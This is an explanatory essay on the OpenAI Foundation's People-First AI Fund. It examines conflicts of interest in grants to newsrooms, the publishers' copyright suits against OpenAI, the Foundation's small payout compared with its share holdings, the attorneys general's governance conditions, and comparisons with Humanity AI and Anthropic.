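Credits work like vouchers for running a company's models, according to Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program* (2024). The Philadelphia Inquirer recently processed more than 270,000 archive images at about 5 cents each, or roughly $13,500 in total. Matt Boggie, its technology chief, said he would rather spend credits on such work than pay for it "on my own dime".

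But a newsroom can spend OpenAI credits only with OpenAI. It will naturally build its archive search on OpenAI's models, and when the credits run out it must start paying or spend staff time moving to another supplier. OpenAI gives away computing power that probably costs it less than the stated value, and it may gain a customer. The Fund's cash doesn't have this effect, because Civil Beat could spend it on a rival's model.

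Newsrooms can reduce their dependence by sharing code. The Inquirer's engineer built Dewey, a chatbot for searching the paper's archive, and published the code. Engineers at the Baltimore Banner and Chicago Public Media have adapted it. A newsroom without credits could try connecting it to another company's model.

The American Journalism Project's grant from the Fund isn't tied to any product, but OpenAI is also offering ChatGPT Enterprise to all the newsrooms in the Project's portfolio (OpenAI, 2026). If the Project pays a newsroom to experiment with AI and ChatGPT is available for free, many editors will choose it even if no one requires it.

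### Reporting on a funder

The Foundation controls OpenAI, and nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI shares. If Hawaii's legislature considered a bill to regulate chatbots and an OpenAI lobbyist testified against it, Civil Beat would have to report on a company controlled by one of its funders. Even without pressure from the Foundation, an editor might put off a critical story because next year's budget looked tight, and readers might suspect this even if the editor never considered it.

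The Fund's grants are one-time awards with few conditions, so the Foundation has little leverage over a newsroom once it has paid, unless the newsroom hopes to apply again. The conflict of interest is larger for journalism than for the Fund's other fields because AI is a major story and directly threatens the news business. AP's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) describes how the AI summaries Google added to its search results in 2024 gave readers less reason to click through to articles, which reduced publishers' advertising revenue.

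Ben Werdmuller has given a first-hand account of the company's Lenfest programme, in which he took part as head of technology at ProPublica, an investigative newsroom. He wrote in *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding* (Werdmuller, 2026) that he never felt he had to relax the newsroom's "extremely careful approach" to AI. He has left ProPublica and describes himself as far from a fan of AI, which makes his account more credible. But it covers how ProPublica used AI, not how it reported on OpenAI. ProPublica also had a second funder for its two AI fellows, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

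Some of OpenAI's other deals give it something in return. It paid for Axios to start newsletters in four more cities, and its products can use Axios's articles to answer questions. Engadget's *Axios partners with OpenAI, forgetting the scorpion stung the frog* accused OpenAI of only pretending to help newsrooms. The Fund's grants and the Lenfest fellowships include no such licence, and Nieman Lab reported in 2024 that OpenAI gets no direct access to the archives of newsrooms in the Lenfest programme.

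Critics of AI companies also pay for journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, plans to spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). Tarbell directly funds reporting on AI, a subject on which its backers have strong views, whereas the Fund mostly helps newsrooms use AI.

### The copyright suits

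While some newsrooms take OpenAI's money, others are suing it. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that the companies had copied millions of its articles to build their products. The Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and the nonprofit Center for Investigative Reporting are among the publishers that have since sued. More than two dozen regional, local and trade publishers filed another suit in September 2026 (Clough, 2026, *Local Publishers Say OpenAI, Microsoft Stole Their News*).

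In April 2025 a federal judicial panel combined a dozen of the earlier cases, including suits by book authors, and sent them to a court in Manhattan. Judge Sidney Stein must now decide whether training AI models on copyrighted work is fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In September 2026 the parties asked him to rule on this question without a trial. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. He had not ruled by 11 November, when Hendrix (2026) reviewed the case in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

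OpenAI argues that its models learn from articles and don't reproduce them. Its expert found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). This finding supports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT rarely repeats articles word for word. It is less relevant to whether OpenAI needed permission to copy them for training, or to summaries that use different words but still save the reader a visit to the newspaper's site.

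The publishers reply that chatbots serve the same purpose as their articles, which is to deliver the news, and they make this argument about both training and retrieval. They also say that the defendants' own experts admit the models didn't need news articles to work on new material, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. The US government has backed OpenAI and Microsoft on fair use, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

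*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works. At the usual legal minimum of $750 per work, damages would come to $8.1 billion. The publishers would get nothing if OpenAI won, and perhaps far less than $8.1 billion if the judge rejected their argument that every article counts separately. A large award would reduce the value of the Foundation's shares, so the Foundation has a financial interest in the defeat of some of its grantees' peers.

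Other courts have recently ruled against OpenAI on narrower questions, without settling whether training is fair use. On 4 December 2026 a federal appeals court revived two media companies' claims over the removal of copyright management information, such as bylines and copyright notices, from articles used for training (Weld, *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Ontario's appeal court has let Canada's largest news organisations pursue their case in the province (Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala, *Goliath v. Goliath*, 2026).

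Few local newsrooms could afford to sue an AI company alone. The Times has spent more than $28 million on its cases against AI companies, over half of what the Fund will give all 163 grantees in 2026. The Fund's published rules don't require grantees to give up copyright claims, so a newsroom could take a grant and still join a suit. But it might hesitate to do so, and OpenAI's lawyers could try to cite the grant as evidence that the newsroom was on good terms with the company.

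### Disclosure, firewalls and pooled funds

The simplest safeguard is to tell readers about the money in the stories it might affect. Axios does this at the end of its article about the American Journalism Project, where it says that OpenAI can use part of Axios's archive and helps fund Axios's local expansion. A list of donors on a separate page is less useful because few readers of a story about OpenAI will look for it.

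An editorial firewall gives editors sole control over coverage. Fundraisers don't assign or cancel stories, and funders don't see them before publication. AI projects make this separation harder to maintain because the money often pays for tools inside the newsroom. If Civil Beat spent its grant on transcription, a reporter investigating OpenAI might use OpenAI-funded transcripts every day.

A pooled fund combines money from several donors before distributing it. Press Forward's Chicago chapter collected nearly $1 million from 12 donors for reporting on immigration and divided it among 12 news organisations. Pooling kept each newsroom from depending on a single donor and made it hard for any donor to punish one newsroom. The American Journalism Project's AI studio offers less of this protection, because OpenAI provides $10 million, or 86%, of the $11.6 million in cash that the Project lists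 for it.

The three grantees have published some of this information. The American Journalism Project's *Product & AI Studio* page lists OpenAI as a supporter and links to an explanation of the partnership, but has no rule about coverage of OpenAI. Digital Democracy lists the foundations that funded the CalMatters platform and the Civil Beat staff who worked on the Hawaii version. Civil Beat would need to add the OpenAI Foundation if it spent any of the new grant on the site. COLab's website has a transparency page. None of the three appears to have published a firewall policy specific to the OpenAI grant.

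COLab's policy would have to cover its teaching as well as its stories, because it could influence which tools journalists across its network of 200 organisations learn to use. COLab could publish its course materials so anyone could check whether a class on ChatGPT also covered rival products and the copyright suits.

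## Whether the sum is too small, and whether it buys influence

The Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025 and gave away about $41 million that year, according to a tax filing that the New York Times reported on in December 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides the holdings into $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion of rights, which are presumably the Foundation's warrant.

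The Fund's 2026 round of $50 million is about 0.03% of those holdings, the same share as a $50 gift from someone with $167,000 in savings. Leaving out the rights raises the share only to 0.036%.

The round is a larger share of the Foundation's giving. Over the past eight months, it approved $1 billion in grant commitments and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report. The round is 5% of those commitments.

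Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, a Californian funder that focuses on low-income workers, called the $40.5 million in grants from the 2025 open call "an embarrassingly small amount of money". The Chronicle of Philanthropy published his remark in *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* on 22 January 2026, two months before the OpenAI Foundation pledged its $1 billion.

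| | Amount | OpenAI holdings | Share of holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 open call | $40.5 million | $130 billion (October 2025) | 0.031% |
| 2026 round | $50 million | $167 billion (end of 2025) | 0.030% |
| Commitments approved in eight months of 2026 | $1 billion | $167 billion (end of 2025) | 0.6% |
| A 5% payout, if the rule applied | $8.35 billion | $167 billion (end of 2025) | 5% |

Howard's complaint applies equally to both rounds of the Fund, but it applies much less to the Foundation as a whole than it did in January. The open call made up nearly all of the Foundation's giving in 2025. Since then, the Foundation has increased its giving mainly through other programmes, while the Fund has stayed at $50 million.

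### The 5% payout rule

US private foundations generally have to spend about 5% of the value of their investments each year on grants and other charitable work. The rule stops a donor from taking a tax deduction and then leaving the money in the foundation indefinitely. At 5%, a foundation with $167 billion would have to spend $8.35 billion a year, enough for 167 rounds of the Fund.

The OpenAI Foundation doesn't have to follow the rule, because it is legally a public charity. Some commentators doubted this after the restructuring. Their doubt was understandable, because the nonprofit received just $4,433 in contributions in 2024, according to WTOP. Ellen Aprill explains why it still qualifies in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, a paper from UCLA's law school.

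Federal law generally limits a private foundation and its insiders to 20% of a company's voting stock. If the OpenAI Foundation were a private foundation, it might have to sell shares or give up some of its votes, even though many of its critics want it to have more control over the company.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have asked for a minimum payout when they reviewed the restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the state's agreement with OpenAI, requires the board to make sure the nonprofit carries out its charitable purpose, but sets no amount or schedule for grants.

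### Wealth in unlisted shares

The usual reply is that the Foundation doesn't have $167 billion in cash to spend. OpenAI isn't listed on a stock exchange, so the Foundation has no public market in which to sell its stake. In its 2024 tax return, OpenAI's nonprofit reported gross receipts of $691,271, less than a tenth of what it gave away that year.

This is a good reason not to expect $8 billion next year, but it doesn't explain why the Fund stayed at $50 million. The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave away $41 million, so it must have found at least $27 million elsewhere. In 2026 it found several hundred million more.

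The Foundation could also sell some shares privately, although private companies often restrict such sales. Its right to appoint OpenAI's directors comes from a separate class of stock, Class N, so selling ordinary shares wouldn't affect that right.

Selling a large part of its stake would still weaken the Foundation's control of the board a little. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months. If votes match ownership, the other shareholders hold 74% of the votes, so they need about 90% of their own votes to remove a director whom the Foundation wants to keep. If the Foundation sold half its stake, they would need about 77%.

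Keeping the shares is risky too. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, many of them Californian nonprofits and foundations, plans to press the Foundation to diversify in case AI valuations collapse. Taylor argues that the Foundation gains when OpenAI does, but a fall in OpenAI's share price would also cut the Foundation's future grants.

### How fast giving should grow

The Foundation's defenders can point to the growth in its giving. The nonprofit gave $7.6 million in 2024 and $41 million in 2025, then approved $1 billion in commitments in eight months. Commitments aren't payments, but the several hundred million dollars already paid out is still many times the 2025 total.

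The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and such a new staff would have trouble choosing $8 billion of grants well. Not For Private Gain (2026) counts the late hiring as part of the problem, and notes that Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI (artificial general intelligence) by the end of the year. If he is right, grants meant to prepare society for AI will be less useful the later they arrive. This argument applies more strongly to the AI resilience programme than to a grant for a jazz archive.

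The Fund could have grown without much more staff, because it already had the applications. Giving all of the nearly 1,700 applicants the average grant of $307,000 would have cost about $520 million, or 0.3% of the Foundation's holdings. That is an upper limit, since some applicants were surely ineligible or weak, but the Foundation could easily have made the Fund two or three times as large.

A bigger Fund might not have been a good use of the money. In a discussion of the 2025 grants on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out where donations do the most good, a commenter named NickLaing guessed, without giving a calculation, that global health charities do 10 to 1,000 times as much good as most of the grantees. If he is even roughly right, the Foundation should put its next $50 million into global health rather than a bigger Fund.

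### The coalition that challenged the restructuring

Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, told the Chronicle that the Foundation was "a glorified corporate social responsibility program" whether it spent $50 million or $50 billion. She objects to who controls the money, which larger grants wouldn't change.

The EyesOnOpenAI coalition formed after OpenAI considered freeing the company from nonprofit control. In May 2025 it met California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In June it urged him to investigate whether OpenAI was using up to $300 billion in charitable assets for private profit, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. The coalition wanted OpenAI to appraise the nonprofit's assets that were unrelated to the business and give them to a new, fully independent nonprofit.

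California had done something similar in the 1990s, when it let nonprofit health insurers become for-profit companies only if their charitable assets stayed in public service. The conversions created separate institutions such as the California Endowment, which had its own governance. Robert Ross helped lead the conversion that created the Endowment and later sat on OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission.

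The coalition didn't get the independent nonprofit it wanted. OpenAI had already dropped its plan to end nonprofit control, and the attorneys general let a revised restructuring go ahead in October 2025. Five weeks later the Foundation named its first 208 grantees. Vox reported that several of them belonged to EyesOnOpenAI.

### Did the grants quiet the critics?

The best-documented grant to a coalition member is the $450,000 in general support that went to PICO California, a network of faith and community groups. Its director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, told the Chronicle that the grant had no limits on advocacy beyond the standard ones for charities, which may not back candidates and may do only limited lobbying. He wrote that "this should only be the beginning" and said PICO would stay active in the coalition and keep pressing the Foundation to give more.

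The Foundation paid the grants too late to buy silence before the attorneys general decided. But applications closed on 8 October and the attorneys general decided at the end of that month, so applicants were waiting for an answer during the last weeks of the review. A group hoping for $450,000 might have chosen its words more carefully. However, EyesOnOpenAI had been campaigning in public for months by then, and the Foundation still funded one of its members.

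PICO's conduct after the award also counts against the charge, although not decisively. McKellar spoke seven weeks after the Foundation announced the grants and was describing plans. He also asked for more grants, which the Foundation could provide more easily than a separate board. One email is far too little to show that the money changed the group's priorities. PICO's later public statements on OpenAI's governance would be better evidence.

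It is hard to measure how much criticism grantees withhold, because they don't publish it. But the Fund's grants are one-time, which keeps the pressure to stay quiet low. The Fund also favoured new applicants in 2026, so past grantees had little to gain from holding back.

OpenAI put more direct pressure on other critics. In its legal fight with Elon Musk, it subpoenaed several nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation, another coalition member. It demanded internal communications about their organising and funding and looked for ties to Musk. Ross called the subpoenas "distressing". A small charity deciding whether to criticise OpenAI may worry more about legal bills than about missing out on a grant.

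### Publicity and political spread

The day after the 2025 announcement, Larks (2025) wrote in a forum post, *The OpenAI Foundation has announced its first round of grants*, that the Foundation seemed to have no real criteria except spreading money across as many politicians' constituencies as possible. Another user, Erich Grunewald, called the grants the most "PR-optimized list of donations" he had ever seen. Half an hour later he added that many of the charities do some good and have the best of intentions.

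A funder trying to please as many politicians as possible would give something to every state. The 2026 round had 163 grants, enough for three in each state, but the recipients come from only 35 states and Washington, D.C. The 2025 round doesn't fit that strategy well either, because California got at least 71 grants, when an even spread by population would have given it about 25.

A narrower version of the charge fits the 2025 numbers better. California's attorney general had power over the restructuring and still supervises the Foundation, so OpenAI had a reason to be generous in California. But the Nonprofit Commission also toured the state, and OpenAI openly favors its home state. These ordinary explanations fit the number of grants equally well.

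The publicity charge is harder to test, because a funder seeking good press and one sincerely trying to help communities would both choose many sympathetic local groups. Local newspapers and radio stations covered the 2025 awards, as they would cover a large grant from anyone. But some of the 2026 projects, such as Medicaid billing, have little publicity value.

In the same thread, a user called LeahC noted that several recipients already worked with OpenAI's partners. Microsoft, for example, is a founding partner and the main tenant of the SOVA Innovation Hub in Virginia. She didn't know whether this was deliberate or reflected who had heard about the grants and could apply at short notice. Microsoft works with many nonprofits, so some overlap would be likely even if the grantees had been chosen at random.

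The Foundation can reply that outside experts helped choose the grantees, which Digital Watch's *People-First AI Fund awards support to 208 US nonprofits* also mentions. That reply would be more convincing if the public knew who the experts were. Without seeing their shortlist, nobody outside the Foundation can tell whether the board changed it.

The terms of the grants are a better defence. The money is unrestricted, so recipients can spend it on rent, and they can use any company's AI or none. That makes the Fund a poor way to sell ChatGPT. It could still help OpenAI indirectly, even if every grantee chose a rival product. Applicants had to show a genuine interest in exploring AI, and hundreds of trusted local groups trying it out may make the technology seem normal and useful.

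Not For Private Gain raises another question, whether the company should have paid. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI, whereas Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their businesses. When the Foundation pays for something OpenAI would otherwise have bought for its own reputation, it spends charitable money to save the company money. The Fund probably isn't a clear case of this, since few companies would pay a legal aid office's general running costs, but it does earn goodwill for the name the charity and the company share.

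### What the attorneys general required

The Foundation's board decides who gets the grants, and most of its members also help run the company. KPBS (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked what might protect the Foundation's independence. Part of the answer is in the published conditions.

Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. Kathy Jennings, who holds the office, spent more than a year on the review with her own outside lawyers and financial advisers. Her conditions are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and California's agreement is similar. These are the ones that matter most for independence:

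- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety committee can delay or stop the release of a model, and its chair can't sit on the company's board.
- Within a year, a second Foundation director must also be off the company's board.
- Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties.
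- The company must give the Foundation the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree, the Foundation's board decides.
- California must get 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, or to a loss of its own right to appoint directors.

The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested delays to two models and had caused other delays by asking for more information. So the Foundation can act against the company's short-term interest, at least on safety.

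Delaware's wording requires two Foundation directors who aren't on the company's board. OpenAI hadn't named the second when Not For Private Gain published its review in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has since met the requirement by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has also worked for the US government. He can observe the company's board meetings but can't vote. California's agreement refers to "at least one current" director, which on a strict reading means someone who was already on the Foundation's board in October 2025. If nobody has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still vote on the company's board.

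The two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website. Their appointments brought more business ties to the board, though that doesn't make them bad judges of a grant to a food bank.

Some of the safeguards also depend on the company. OpenAI's chief compliance officer helps deliver the training on putting the mission ahead of private interests. The free staff and services save the Foundation money, but relying on the company's employees makes it less separate from the company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff of its own dedicated to overseeing the company.

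The conditions protect the Foundation's control of OpenAI much more than the independence of its grants. They don't require an outside committee to choose recipients, or require directors with company roles to step aside when a critic applies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark also controls a drug business and pays for research with the proceeds, but critics of OpenAI told the Chronicle that the Danish foundation's board is fully independent and its yearly grants are large and predictable.

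### Humanity AI and Anthropic

Humanity AI's $10 million call supports projects that help communities govern AI, build it on their own terms or challenge it. Its executive director, Beth Goldberg, said she wanted to see a better future "with AI or without it". A tenants' group that wanted to fight a landlord's screening algorithm would fit this call well. It would have found it harder to get a grant from the People-First AI Fund unless it also wanted to use AI.

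The difference isn't absolute. In its 2026 call, the OpenAI Foundation also welcomed groups that help residents shape how AI is used in cultural life or make informed decisions about AI tools, though it didn't invite opposition.

Humanity AI has ten founding partners, including the Ford, MacArthur and Mellon foundations, and plans to spend $500 million over five years. None of the ten controls a leading AI company. They have their own preferences, and an applicant who thinks AI is mostly harmless may feel as unwelcome there as a sceptic would at the Fund. But because there are ten funders, a grantee that annoys one of them is less likely to lose its funding.

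Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, builds its nonprofit programme around its own product. According to Boston 25 News, about 25,000 nonprofits use Claude for Nonprofits, and most of them have fewer than ten staff. In October 2026 Anthropic added a plugin it developed with 30 nonprofits and expanded a scheme that places fellows in charities to help them use Claude. The Montgomery County Food Bank in Texas already uses Claude to schedule pickups and deliveries, and two fellows will work on its inventory system.

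This may be more useful to a small charity than cash, because someone who knows the software comes and fixes the problem, but it also leaves the charity with systems built on Claude. The People-First AI Fund's grantees can choose any supplier but have to find the expertise themselves. Critics say that AI companies use such gifts to win public goodwill, a criticism that applies more to a programme named after a product than to a cash grant. Anthropic replies that it is a public benefit corporation and balances its commercial interests with the public good.

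The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic is a company and the Fund belongs to a charity. OpenAI's gifts of credits to newsrooms are closer to Anthropic's approach. Anthropic has also proposed a public benefit fund with 5% of its shares. That fund could make large donations, but shareholders must approve it after the company goes public.

### What the grant schedule discloses

US charities file a public tax return, Form 990, every year. Its grant schedule lists each US organisation that received more than $5,000, with the amount and the purpose. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) used tax data of this kind to name the recipients of the nonprofit's 2024 safety grants.

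The schedule for 2025 should therefore list the amount each of the 208 open-call grantees received, which the Foundation has never published. That would show whether California, which got a third of the grants, also got a third of the money, and how much went to members of EyesOnOpenAI. The $41 million total is close to the $40.5 million from the open call, so the six board-directed grants will probably appear in the return for 2026.

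A charity whose financial year ends in December must normally file its return by mid-May and can get an extension to mid-November. The 2025 return became public in early December 2026, which suggests the Foundation took the extra time. If it does so again, the amounts for the 163 grantees of 2026 will appear in late 2027, more than a year after the announcement. The Foundation could publish them sooner, and some grantees, such as Community Connections, have already published theirs.

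The schedule won't show who applied unsuccessfully, how the reviewers scored them, or whether the board changed the shortlist. It will also list only the first recipient of each grant. If the American Journalism Project passes its grant on to twenty newsrooms, the Foundation's return will show one payment, and readers will have to look for the newsrooms in the Project's own return.
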